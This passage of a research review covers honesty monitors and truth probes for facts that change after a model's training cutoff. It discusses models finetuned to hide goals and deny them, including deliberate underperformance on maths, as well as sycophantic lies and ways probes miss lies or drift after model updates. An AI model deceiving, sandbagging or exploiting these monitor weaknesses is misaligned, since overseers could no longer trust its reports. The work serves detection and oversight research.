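|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| Alpaca | 73.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama-2 | 56.6% | 72.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 39.7% | 52.6% |
| Falcon | 44.9% | 61.0% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 30.2% | 52.8% |

Changeable facts were easier to update in every model but the original LLaMA. Among the most famous subjects, the trend was broadly the same.

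The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Marjanović and colleagues sampled answers with and without the passage and computed the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This score depends on how likely the new answer was without the passage. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the new answer to 98% for two facts. For a static fact, the new answer might have started at 2%, giving a divergence of about 5.4 bits. For a changeable fact with several stored answers, it might have started at 40%, giving a divergence of at most 2.4 bits. The static fact scores more than twice as high, even though the new answer ends up equally likely in both cases.

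The choice of facts probably matters too. By keeping only confident answers, Fierro and colleagues left out many of the facts for which a model has several competing answers. Marjanović and colleagues think this competition makes a fact hard to update. The number of edits is also an imperfect measure of change, because editors correct mistakes as well as record new events. Jeripity Venkata tested edit counts on mostly stable facts about films and books and found that they didn't predict which facts would be hard to override with a document. Popular facts were the hard ones, once the model had committed to its own answer. But that study counted edits to everything about a subject, which may have hidden a real effect.

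The MuLan result is probably the better guide for an office with one well-known holder at the training cutoff, because MuLan measured whether the new answer replaced a confident old one. For an office with many past holders and little news coverage, a retrieved report may compete with several stored names. All of this evidence comes from models' answers, and a truth probe might give different results.

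### A retrieved report that names B

If a search returns a news report that B took over from A in January 2025, then on the evidence so far, a fixed truth probe would probably score "B holds the office" as true and "A holds the office" as false, while its scores for statements about unrelated cities would stay about the same. The next table gives predictions for other documents, because no published study seems to have measured these scores for real changes of office.

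| Document in the prompt | Conflict with stored knowledge? | Person most likely to score as the current holder | Actual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | A | B |
| Accurate report that B succeeded A | Yes | B | B |
| Fabricated report that C succeeded A | Yes | C | B |
| Profile of A from 2023 | No | A | B |
| Novel, labelled as fiction, in which C holds the office | Only within the story | A | B |

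The probe is right only when the document is accurate and up to date. The 2023 profile is perhaps the most worrying case because it agrees with the training text. A conflict probe wouldn't respond to it, and it could make the outdated claim look better supported. A fabricated report would at least trigger the conflict probe, although an accurate report would produce the same signal.

Augenstein reports that real retrieved documents contradict a model's stored knowledge much less often than artificial datasets suggest. But when a fact has changed since the training cutoff, any accurate, current document about it will contradict what the model learned. In the same research, models made more use of documents published after the claim they were checking, which is mildly encouraging.

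The score for B could also be lower if the model told the user that A holds the office before searching, because that reply would already be in the prompt when the report arrives. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed a document less often after committing to an answer, and Lampinen and colleagues found that earlier replies can change a probe's scores for a whole topic.

None of these studies tested whether "A held the office in 2023" would keep its high score after such a report. It might not, given the sensitivity to irrelevant text that Schouten and colleagues found and the topic-wide reversals in long conversations.

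It also remains unclear whether the probe would be following the report or the answer that the model is about to give. Researchers could test this with Jeripity Venkata's two instructions by showing a model the same report twice, telling it once to answer only from the document and once to use its own knowledge. The model would usually answer B the first time and A the second. If the score for "B holds the office" stayed high both times, the truth direction would be following the report. If the score fell under the second instruction, the direction would be closer to the model's intended answer, and a high score would be little evidence that the model represents the claim as true.

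## Is a model lying when it repeats an outdated fact?

A model that repeats an outdated fact usually isn't lying. Suppose A has left office, but a model asked in 2026 names A as the office-holder because it believes A still is. The answer is inaccurate because it doesn't match the world, but honest because it matches the model's belief. An honesty monitor, which watches a deployed model for statements the model believes are false, is meant to measure only honesty.

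In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argued that many tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. Their own benchmark elicits a model's belief and checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. By this standard, a model that gives the outdated answer A both with and without pressure is honest in 2026, while a model that switches from A to B under pressure is dishonest, even though B is the right answer.

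### Two denials of recent events

In January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen". That version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026). Without a web search, the model would have given the same denial whether or not the capture had happened, so it can't have been hiding what it knew.

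Wired described such answers as expected behaviour for a model with an old cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, two days after the attack, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves dishonesty. The cutoff explains why the model's answer was wrong without a search, and the lack of a search explains why the user received that answer.

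The denial still seems worse than an ordinary stale answer, because a model with no information after September 2024 has no basis for being so sure about January 2026. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, provide a way to describe the problem. They asked models to rate how likely an answer was to be correct (belief, b) and, separately, how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment, c). The gap between the two is

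Γ = c − b

Suppose ChatGPT had rated its denial 0.55 for belief and 0.95 for commitment. The gap of 0.40 would show that the denial was overconfident, but the denial wouldn't be a lie, because ChatGPT would still have rated it more likely true than false.

Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, it had no internet access at first, and it denied that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that its replies repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. It apologised once it could search the web, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

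The best sign that this disbelief was sincere comes from another user's conversations. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, quotes a summary of the model's reasoning while it edited a newsletter about recent AI news. The model treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. The user had only asked for writing help, so the model had no obvious reason to pretend.

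ChatGPT's first answer did not draw on news of the raid, whereas Gemini 3 kept to its answer after Karpathy had given it contrary evidence. This difference matters for a monitor. Whether an answer kept despite contrary evidence counts as a lie depends on what it means for a model to believe something.

### What makes a falsehood a knowing one?

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give a definition that avoids the question of intent. Let r be the model's final response and C everything that comes before it, including any reasoning. The response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s such that

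Bel(not s | C)

which means that the model, given that context, believes s is false. The definition doesn't require s to be false in the world, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. It also leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

They count a model as believing a statement if any one of three criteria holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
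2. The model has an incentive to deny the statement, but asserts it with high probability after a minimal change to the prompt removes that incentive.
3. The model predicts some training text well, and could do so only by internalising that the statement is true.

A falsehood is contextual if the first criterion establishes the belief, because the transcript alone then shows that the model contradicted what it had been told. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, and identifying them requires further knowledge about the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues make a partial exception for well-known facts, which they call pseudo-contextual. For example, any competent model believes that Paris is in France, so it hardly matters which model produced the transcript.

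Facts that change don't fit this exception. Who governs a country is well known, but what a model believes about it depends on the model's training cutoff. "A holds the office" is a sincere error from a model trained on text up to December 2023, but could be a lie from one trained on text up to mid-2026. A dataset of labelled lies about current affairs therefore can't be reused for different models, even though reuse is the main practical advantage of contextual and pseudo-contextual examples.

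The criteria can also conflict. If a search result names B as the office-holder but the training text always named A, the model believes B holds the office under the first criterion and A under the third. Meeting any one criterion is enough, so on a literal reading the model believes both and would be knowingly stating a falsehood whichever name it gave. Hollinsworth and colleagues presumably meant newer evidence in the context to take priority. That works when the model accepts the evidence, but Gemini 3 apparently didn't accept it.

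### Can probes detect lies that the transcript doesn't reveal?

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts whose labels come from the context alone. Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers. When testing the probes, they often added a follow-up question themselves and compared the probe's scores for the two possible replies. They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, which the training data largely lacked.

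The first test used multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. A hint then pushed the model towards a different answer, and the probe had to detect whether the new response differed from the original. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and a much simpler baseline were both close to perfect. The baseline was the probability that the model gave to admitting the change when asked.

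The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. All the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Another language model had labelled the answers by whether they were false, so treating the false ones as lies assumes that the models had learned the truth. That assumption is reasonable for censored history, but the same procedure would wrongly label outdated answers as lies because they are false.

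For the third test, the researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A probe had to separate denials of the model's real goal from denials of goals it didn't have:

| Finetuned model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Secretly treats the user as male | 0.83 |
| Secretly treats the user as female | 0.81 |
| Deliberately does badly at maths | 0.63 |

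The model's answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" again did about as well as the probe (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908). This is encouraging for monitoring, but it suggests that the model would readily report many of these lies when asked.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With those users, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal and 2% of its honest ones. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to free customers. They give a similar explanation for the maths model, on which the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the prompt included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. Both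 explanations are plausible, but it is hard to tell whether the probe has failed or the model lacks the belief.

Earlier probes had done much worse. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built seven of these eight models for *Did you lie?*. In their tests, the median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones (0.50 is chance). They also point out that a model finetuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

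### Probes that follow something other than belief

Honesty probes can work well on one type of lie and fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five types of truth: definitions, observations about the world, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked on the other four types, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

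One of these datasets consists of sycophantic lies. The researchers first recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked the questions again in messages from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The probes' failure on these lies seems to come partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

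The other dataset puts true and false statements after a prompt asking the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies here because they violate what the user expects. Under the definition in *Telling FIBS*, a statement the model believes isn't a lie under any prompt, so an ideal monitor of knowing falsehoods would have an AUROC near 0 on these labels. A monitor of violated expectations would score near 1, and the probes scored about 0.55, which means they tracked neither.

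A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model represents something the datasets share. But training such a probe requires examples of each type of lie in advance.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar problem with probes for deceptive intent. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement under an honest and a deceptive system prompt and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The standard pair of prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single alternative raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the pairs.

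The standard probe did worst on MASK's "known facts" category. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this category as testing whether a model under pressure will honestly report widely documented facts from its training. The probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best matched probe reached 0.697.

In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model told the truth, but the standard probe flagged its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

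von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such confusions directly. They built datasets in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the belief of the character the model was playing, or broke a formatting instruction. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A probe that follows likelihood would leave a sincere stale answer unflagged for the wrong reason, since the old name is also the likely one.

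Much of the test data also excludes every case in which an honest answer is false. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, and Cooney and colleagues did the same for their prompted lies. This filter is sensible because it makes sure the model knows the answer, but a detector of inaccurate statements and a detector of dishonest ones could get identical scores on such data, just as the possible targets of a truth probe agree on stable facts.

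### Four answers about one office

The distinction is easiest to apply to the office that passed from A to B in January 2025. In each row of this table, a model with a December 2023 cutoff answers a question in 2026 about who holds the office:

| The model's answer | What it believes | True in 2026? | What an honesty monitor should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", with nothing about the office in the prompt | A | No | No lie |
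| "B", a name it gives in order to mislead the user | A | Yes | Lie |
| "A", after a search result named B | B if it accepted the result, otherwise A | No | Lie if it accepted the result, otherwise no lie |
| "B", from a news report that it thinks is fake | A | Yes | Lie if it states B as fact, no lie if it attributes the claim to the report |

The monitor should not flag a sincere but outdated answer, and it probably wouldn't. The user would then get the wrong name even though the monitor was working correctly. A truth probe fitted to stable facts should score "A holds the office" as true, and a probe for deceptive intent would have no intent to detect. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct wouldn't reveal the error either. Asad and colleagues found that low reported belief was a good sign of deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 for instructed lies. But some models trained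 to give false answers after a trigger phrase reported high belief in those answers. A model that learned from years of news that A holds the office should be at least as confident.

A model can lie by saying something true. Suppose its training text says that A holds an office, but A's best-known rival, B, has since taken over. If a system prompt tells the model to conceal who holds the office, it might lie by naming B. A standard truth probe has a reasonable chance of catching this lie, because the training text contradicts "B holds the office". The chance is lower if the probe partly tracks whether the model is following instructions, since the model is following the system prompt when it tells this lie.

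The lie is also harder to catch if the model is trying to please the user. If the user correctly mentions that B is now in office, the model might agree while still believing that it's A. Ying and colleagues' probes could barely distinguish this kind of sycophantic lie from an honest answer. Even if a monitor correctly flagged the lie, anyone who checked it against the news would count a false alarm, because B really is in office.

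If a model repeats the old answer after a search returns the new one, a probe trained on FIBS would probably flag the answer, because the probe's training data includes assistants that misrepresent earlier tool results. A fixed truth probe might flag it too, since a document in the prompt can shift the truth direction. But neither flag would show whether the model accepted the search result. If the model dismissed the result as fiction, as Gemini 3 seems to have done with the year 2025, its answer was sincere but contradicted good evidence. The flag would still be useful to the user, but "contradicts the search result" would be a more accurate label than "lie".

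Asad and colleagues also had models rate their answers again in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. In this case, that check would lead to the opposite error, which is missing a lie. The fresh conversation would not include the search result, so the model would rate "A" as probably correct even if it had accepted the news about B and then lied.

When a model gives the correct answer from a document it doubts, the case is similar to the exam questions with hints, because the prompt moves the model away from the answer it would give unaided. The probes were very good at detecting that, so a monitor built the same way might well flag the answer.

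However, the probe may have succeeded by detecting reliance on outside help, whether or not the model considered the answer false. One of the two follow-up questions in that test was "Would you have given the same answer without outside help?" A model that reads a news report, believes it and answers B would also have to reply "No". If an office changed hands after the training cutoff, a model that correctly names the new holder from a search has relied on outside help, so a monitor using this question could raise a false alarm. A question about truthfulness might avoid this problem, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't report using one with the hints.

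Whether an answer is honest also depends on its wording. "According to this report, B holds the office" is honest even if the model represents the report as fake, although the answer should ideally mention that doubt. A probe that averages over the whole response could easily miss the difference between attributing a claim and asserting it.

### How a good honesty monitor can miss most false answers

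Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers about current affairs. Of these, 300 are sincerely stale and 20 are lies that are also false. The monitor catches 18 of the lies and flags 1% of everything else:

| Type of answer | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies that are also false | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sincere but stale | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Honest and true | 97 | 9,583 | 9,680 |
| All answers | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

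Recall is the share of target cases that the monitor flags. With the same monitor and the same flags, recall is 90% (18 out of 20) if the target is statements the model believes to be false, but about 7% (21 out of 320) if the target is statements that are false in the world.

In general, if there are L lies and S stale answers, and the monitor flags a share r of the lies and a share f of the stale answers, its recall against present truth is

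(rL + fS) / (L + S)

The number of stale answers, S, grows as the model ages. With 900 stale answers instead of 300, recall measured against present truth would fall to 27 out of 920, or about 3%, even though the monitor would detect lies just as well.

Unflagged answers are also only slightly more likely to be true than answers in general. Before monitoring, 3.2% of the answers are false. Among the answers that the monitor doesn't flag, 299 out of 9,882 are false, or 3.0%. The gap between the two measures grows when the model tells lies that happen to be true. If it told five more lies that each named the current holder, and the monitor caught them all, recall against belief would rise to 92%, but the monitor would have five more false alarms when measured against present truth.

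A recall of 90% at a 1% false-positive rate is also optimistic for most current detectors. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the code for an earlier probe, and correcting it lowered the probe's recall at that rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on lies from four models, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies from any model.

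In their hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. As in the office example, the same sentence can be honest or a lie. Several of the detectors responded mainly to the wording of the denial. A direction computed from questions the model can and can't answer separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

At 47% recall, the monitor in the example would catch about nine of the 20 lies. Fewer than one in ten of the statements it flagged would then be lies, and its recall measured against what is true now would be about 4%.

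## How should a monitor be built and tested for facts that change?

Developers already run probes on live traffic, but the ones they have described detect misuse, not outdated claims. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. Their test sets cover long prompts, multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around safeguards, but none separates old facts from new ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that screens exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither the paper's main text nor Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, discusses changing facts. The omission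 is reasonable, since a request for help with a weapon is harmful regardless of recent events. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) instead targets models that cheat on a task to get a high score.

A monitor for changing facts could still use the design of these systems. The Claude probe sent about 5.5% of a month's traffic to a slower and more accurate classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05%. Similarly, the monitor could use scores that take little compute to select which answers need a web search. Most of the evidence on how to build one comes from research on much smaller models.

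### Labels that match the cutoff

Researchers often label claims by checking them against current sources. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in other models' answers, and counted those it couldn't support as hallucinated. A linear probe trained on such labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

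This kind of label is wrong for an honesty monitor when an office has changed hands. If the model names the old holder and the search finds the new one, the label is "hallucinated", although the model repeated what it had learned. A probe trained on many such labels would partly learn which facts tend to change, like the probe retrained on relabelled offices in the second section.

These errors would be hard to notice among the other labelling errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling process wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered names and dates. Outdated facts may well cause far fewer errors than that, but those errors all concern current affairs and all push the score in the same direction, so a probe can learn them. Obeso and colleagues also found that labelled answers from one model can train good probes for others,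 but for current affairs this is safe only between models with similar cutoffs.

A better label is whether the claim was true at the model's cutoff, taken from records with start and end dates, such as those in Wikidata. The cutoff itself is uncertain, though. Elbadry and colleagues measured what this uncertainty costs a drift probe. They assumed that the true cutoff could be anywhere within a certain distance of the stated one, and dropped every training fact whose label would depend on where it was:

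| Assumed error in the cutoff | Training facts kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.882 |
| Up to 3 months | 93.3% | 0.856 |
| Up to 6 months | 84.0% | 0.853 |
| Up to 12 months | 70.9% | 0.840 |

An operator who knows the cutoff only to within a year loses about 0.04. More than half of that loss already appears when the uncertainty is three months, perhaps because facts that changed close to the cutoff are especially informative. The test set stayed the same, so these figures measure the loss from discarding training data, not from getting the cutoff wrong. The same rule would work for truth labels. If A took office within a year of the stated cutoff, "A holds the office" should be left out of the training set.

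Adding dates to the test claims avoids some of these problems, because "A held the office in 2023" stays true after A leaves, unlike "A holds the office". But the TimeStress results showed that models link facts to dates only loosely, so some dated claims will get the wrong score for reasons unrelated to drift. People also mostly ask about the present without naming a year, so the test set needs both dated and undated claims. Otherwise the probe would be untested on much of what it is used for. The monitor's reports should carry a date too, such as "consistent with training text up to December 2023" instead of "true".

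A prompt can also shift a truth probe's scores toward the beliefs of another period. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Truth probes then scored falsehoods that people believed in 1500 as closer to true, and the models called 41% to 89% of them true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that the probe's scores changed little when they finetuned a model to play historical figures, so the effect may depend on how the model takes on the role. A developer should therefore fit and test the probe with the system prompt that the deployed model will use.

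### Settled facts for training, changed facts for testing

The probe's training set should exclude claims about who currently holds an office. If these claims are labeled by present-day facts, the probe learns turnover rates. If they are labeled by the facts at the cutoff, the operator can't tell whether a high score for "A holds the office" comes from a general truth direction or from training on similar claims.

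However, a probe trained only on cities and Spanish words, with no claims about political offices, might fail on such claims for reasons unrelated to time. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes needed varied training data to work on new kinds of prompt. Adding settled history is a reasonable compromise. "X governed Pennsylvania in 1998" uses the same vocabulary as a claim about the current governor, but no future election can change its label.

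The test set should contain three groups of changeable facts: those that changed after the cutoff, those that could have changed but didn't, and those that changed shortly before the cutoff. Each group should have its own score, because a single overall score would hide failures on facts that changed after the cutoff if most of the test set is stable. All claims about one office should also be in the same split, or the probe could do well by memorising the office.

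### Which answers should the system look up?

A truth probe can't detect that A has left, so the system needs another way to choose which answers to check. In Elbadry and colleagues' simulation, each method chose 20% of the test questions for a database to answer, and the model's own answers stood for the rest. The hazard score is their formula for past turnover. The table gives the share of stale facts that each method caught, averaged over the six models:

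| Method | All facts | Facts with an earlier change | Facts without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correctness probe | 29% | Not reported | Not reported |
| First-token entropy | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Hazard score | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The correctness probe had the same design and read the same activations as the drift probe, so its low score shows how much the training labels matter. The hazard score is a strong alternative where good records exist, and it works for models whose activations are unavailable. For facts with no recorded change, the drift probe scores only four points higher than entropy, which needs no training.

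The 63% may be closer to the maximum than it looks. For Llama-2, about 61% of the questions about later years concerned changed facts, so checking 20% of the questions could cover at most a third of the changed facts. The paper doesn't make clear whether "stale facts" means all changed facts or only answers that name a former holder. By the same calculation, the average maximum across all six models is about 71% under the first definition and higher under the second.

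The simulation gave every checked question the correct answer for its date, so it measures only how well each method chooses questions. A real search may find an old profile of A or nothing useful. If it returned the right answer 80% of the time, the drift probe would fix about 50% of the stale facts, roughly what the hazard score achieves with a perfect database. Search quality can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

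The gain in overall accuracy was also modest. With 20% of questions checked, accuracy was 76.5% for the drift probe, 73.0% for first-token entropy and 71.7% for random choice. Matching the drift probe's accuracy using entropy required checking 29% of the questions. The accuracy levels are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of correct answers, as explained in an earlier section, so the differences between methods are more informative than the levels.

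A drift probe can work almost as well with labelled data from only a few relations. A probe trained on four relations had an AUROC of 0.785 on 14 new ones, compared with 0.807 for probes trained on 17. But the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters, and all the questions had short answers. Probes might work better on larger models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that lie detectors improved with model capability across 31 open models of up to a trillion parameters, at least when prompts told the models to lie. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for drift.

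### Combining three scores

A monitor could combine a truth score, a drift score and a conflict signal, since each measures something different about the same claim. No one has tested this combination. The next table lists a suggested action for each pattern of results when the model makes a claim about the office.

| Truth score | Drift score | Conflict | Action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
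| High | Low | No | Send the answer | A died in office last month, so the answer is stale |
| High | High | No | Search before answering | The search returns a profile of A from 2023 |
| High | Either | Yes | Check the document's date and source, and tell the user if the answer contradicts it | The document is a convincing fake |
| Low | Low | No | Send to honesty review | The answer is honest, but the name is unfamiliar |
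| Low | High | No | Search, and send to honesty review whatever the search finds | The model honestly guessed that B had taken over |
| Low | Either | Yes | Compare the answer with the document, then review | Reviewers can't tell whether the model accepted the document |

In the fifth row, a successful search shouldn't cancel the honesty review, because a true answer can still be a lie.

When the prompt contains a document, the monitor should score the claim twice, with and without the document. The second pass takes extra computation, but it shows whether the document changed the score.

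The search has to happen before the user sees the answer, while an honesty review can usually wait. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes inside the engines that serve models. Some probes can stop an answer, while others only observe. Operators can choose in advance whether an answer goes out when a probe takes too long. If a drift score is late, sending the answer with a note about the training cutoff seems better than blocking it.

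In the previous section's example, 300 of 10,000 answers were stale. Suppose the system looks up 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, including 63% of the stale ones, and the search is right 80% of the time. It would correct about 151 stale answers, or one for every 13 searches, and 149 would remain. The real rate could be quite different, because far more of the facts in the simulation had changed than in this example.

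Most of the remaining errors would be in the first row, where no signal triggers a search. Regularly checking recent answers against news of changes in office would catch some of these errors, such as those caused by unexpected resignations, without using the model's activations.

### Rechecking the probe after each update

Updating a model can break a probe trained on the earlier version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models for four targets, such as harmful requests and personal data, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Compressing the weights to a lower precision lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Finetuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The rate also varied by target, from 8% for refusals to 57% for personal data. None of the probes was a truth probe, so the rate for an honesty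 monitor is unknown. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still present but represented differently.

This check needs a measure besides AUROC, because the false positive rate at a fixed threshold can rise while AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

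A shift in scores can cause this. Suppose the scores of honest answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the scores of both lies and honest answers, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold flags about 15% of honest answers.

Both studies found repairs that need no new labels. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold until it flagged 1% of them again. Duan used the same prompts in the old and new models to fit a map M from new activations to old ones, so that

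M h(new) ≈ h(old)

and then applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This restored every probe that needed repair in a test of 216 cases. Shire and Kim found that such a map can still leave the false-positive rate far from its target, so the operator should reset the threshold afterwards.

Changing facts complicate both repairs. Suppose the reference set of honest answers includes "A holds the office", and the developer then trains the model on news that B has taken over. The claim was honest from the old model but would be a lie from the new one. If it stays in the reference set, the operator may raise the threshold to let it through. A map fitted on this claim would push its new activation back towards the old "true" one and partly hide the update from the probe. The reference set for repairs should therefore contain only stable facts, and changed facts should be tested separately,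 with new labels.

How much rechecking is worthwhile depends on the change:

- After finetuning, a knowledge edit or a new model version, rerun the full test set, reset the threshold and update the labels to the new cutoff.
- After compression to a lower precision, a quick check on stable facts is probably enough.
- After a change of batch size or numerical precision in serving, the risk is lower still for probes that read the prompt, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). An honesty monitor usually reads the answer, so it still needs a quick check.
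- After a change of retrieval system, score stable and changed facts again with typical documents from the new system in the prompt. The weights are the same, but even irrelevant text can shift a truth probe's scores, and a new search index may return older pages.

### The missing test

The most useful experiment would fit a truth direction to stable facts, freeze it, and use it to score claims about offices that changed hands after the training cutoff. It would vary four things: whether the claim names the old or new holder, whether it has a date, whether the prompt contains a report of the change, and whether the developer has updated the model with the news. That gives 16 scores for each office.

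Suppose that the office passed from A to B on the same dates as before, and that the update consists of further training on text up to mid-2026. The table shows whose undated claim should score as true if the direction follows each of the four targets from the first section:

| Condition | Present truth | Truth as of training | Most often asserted in training | Asserted in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
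| No document, before the update | B | A | A | No prediction |
| The same, for an office where A replaced Z just before the cutoff | B | A | Probably Z | No prediction |
| Report from 2026 naming B, before the update | B | A | A | B |
| Profile from 2023 naming A, before the update | B | A | A | A |
| No document, after the update | B | B | A, unless new text outnumbers old | No prediction |
| Report from 2026 naming B, after the update | B | B | A, unless new text outnumbers old | B |

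The test needs the second row because the truth at the cutoff and the most common claim usually agree. It needs the old profile because present truth and what the prompt asserts are the same when a report is accurate. If B scored as true without a document or an update, the likely explanations would be leaked news or a forecast.

The dated claim "A held the office in 2023" should stay true in every row, so a fall in its score would mean that the report or the update had damaged a correct memory. "B holds the office in 2026" is true now, but before the update the training text doesn't establish whether it is true. If its scores were high with the report and scattered without it, that would be good evidence that the direction follows the prompt.

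Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- The same number of offices that didn't change hands, matched for past turnover and fame, with the likeliest successor in B's place, to help rule out a turnover forecast.
- An update and a report that name C, who never held the office. If C then scores as true, the direction follows the new text whether or not it is accurate.
- Stable facts in every condition. If their scores also fall after the update, the frozen probe has gone stale, and the result says little about the office.

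The researchers should also record the model's answer each time. In Ghosh's experiment, removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role on the models' answers by at most 13%, so answers can change mostly through mechanisms other than those directions. The test should include the two instructions suggested earlier, one to answer from the report and one to answer from the model's own knowledge. Any claim about lying would need independent evidence of what the model believes. AISI's researchers, for example, verified the hidden beliefs of their test models by reading the models' written reasoning.

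With 200 changed offices and 200 unchanged ones, the main design needs 6,400 scores, which take little compute on an open model. It would estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of each group that scores as true. The further training would take more compute, but a first version could use weight edits instead or leave out the update. Much of the data already exists, since Elbadry and colleagues have published dated histories for 1,342 facts and the city and translation statements are also available.
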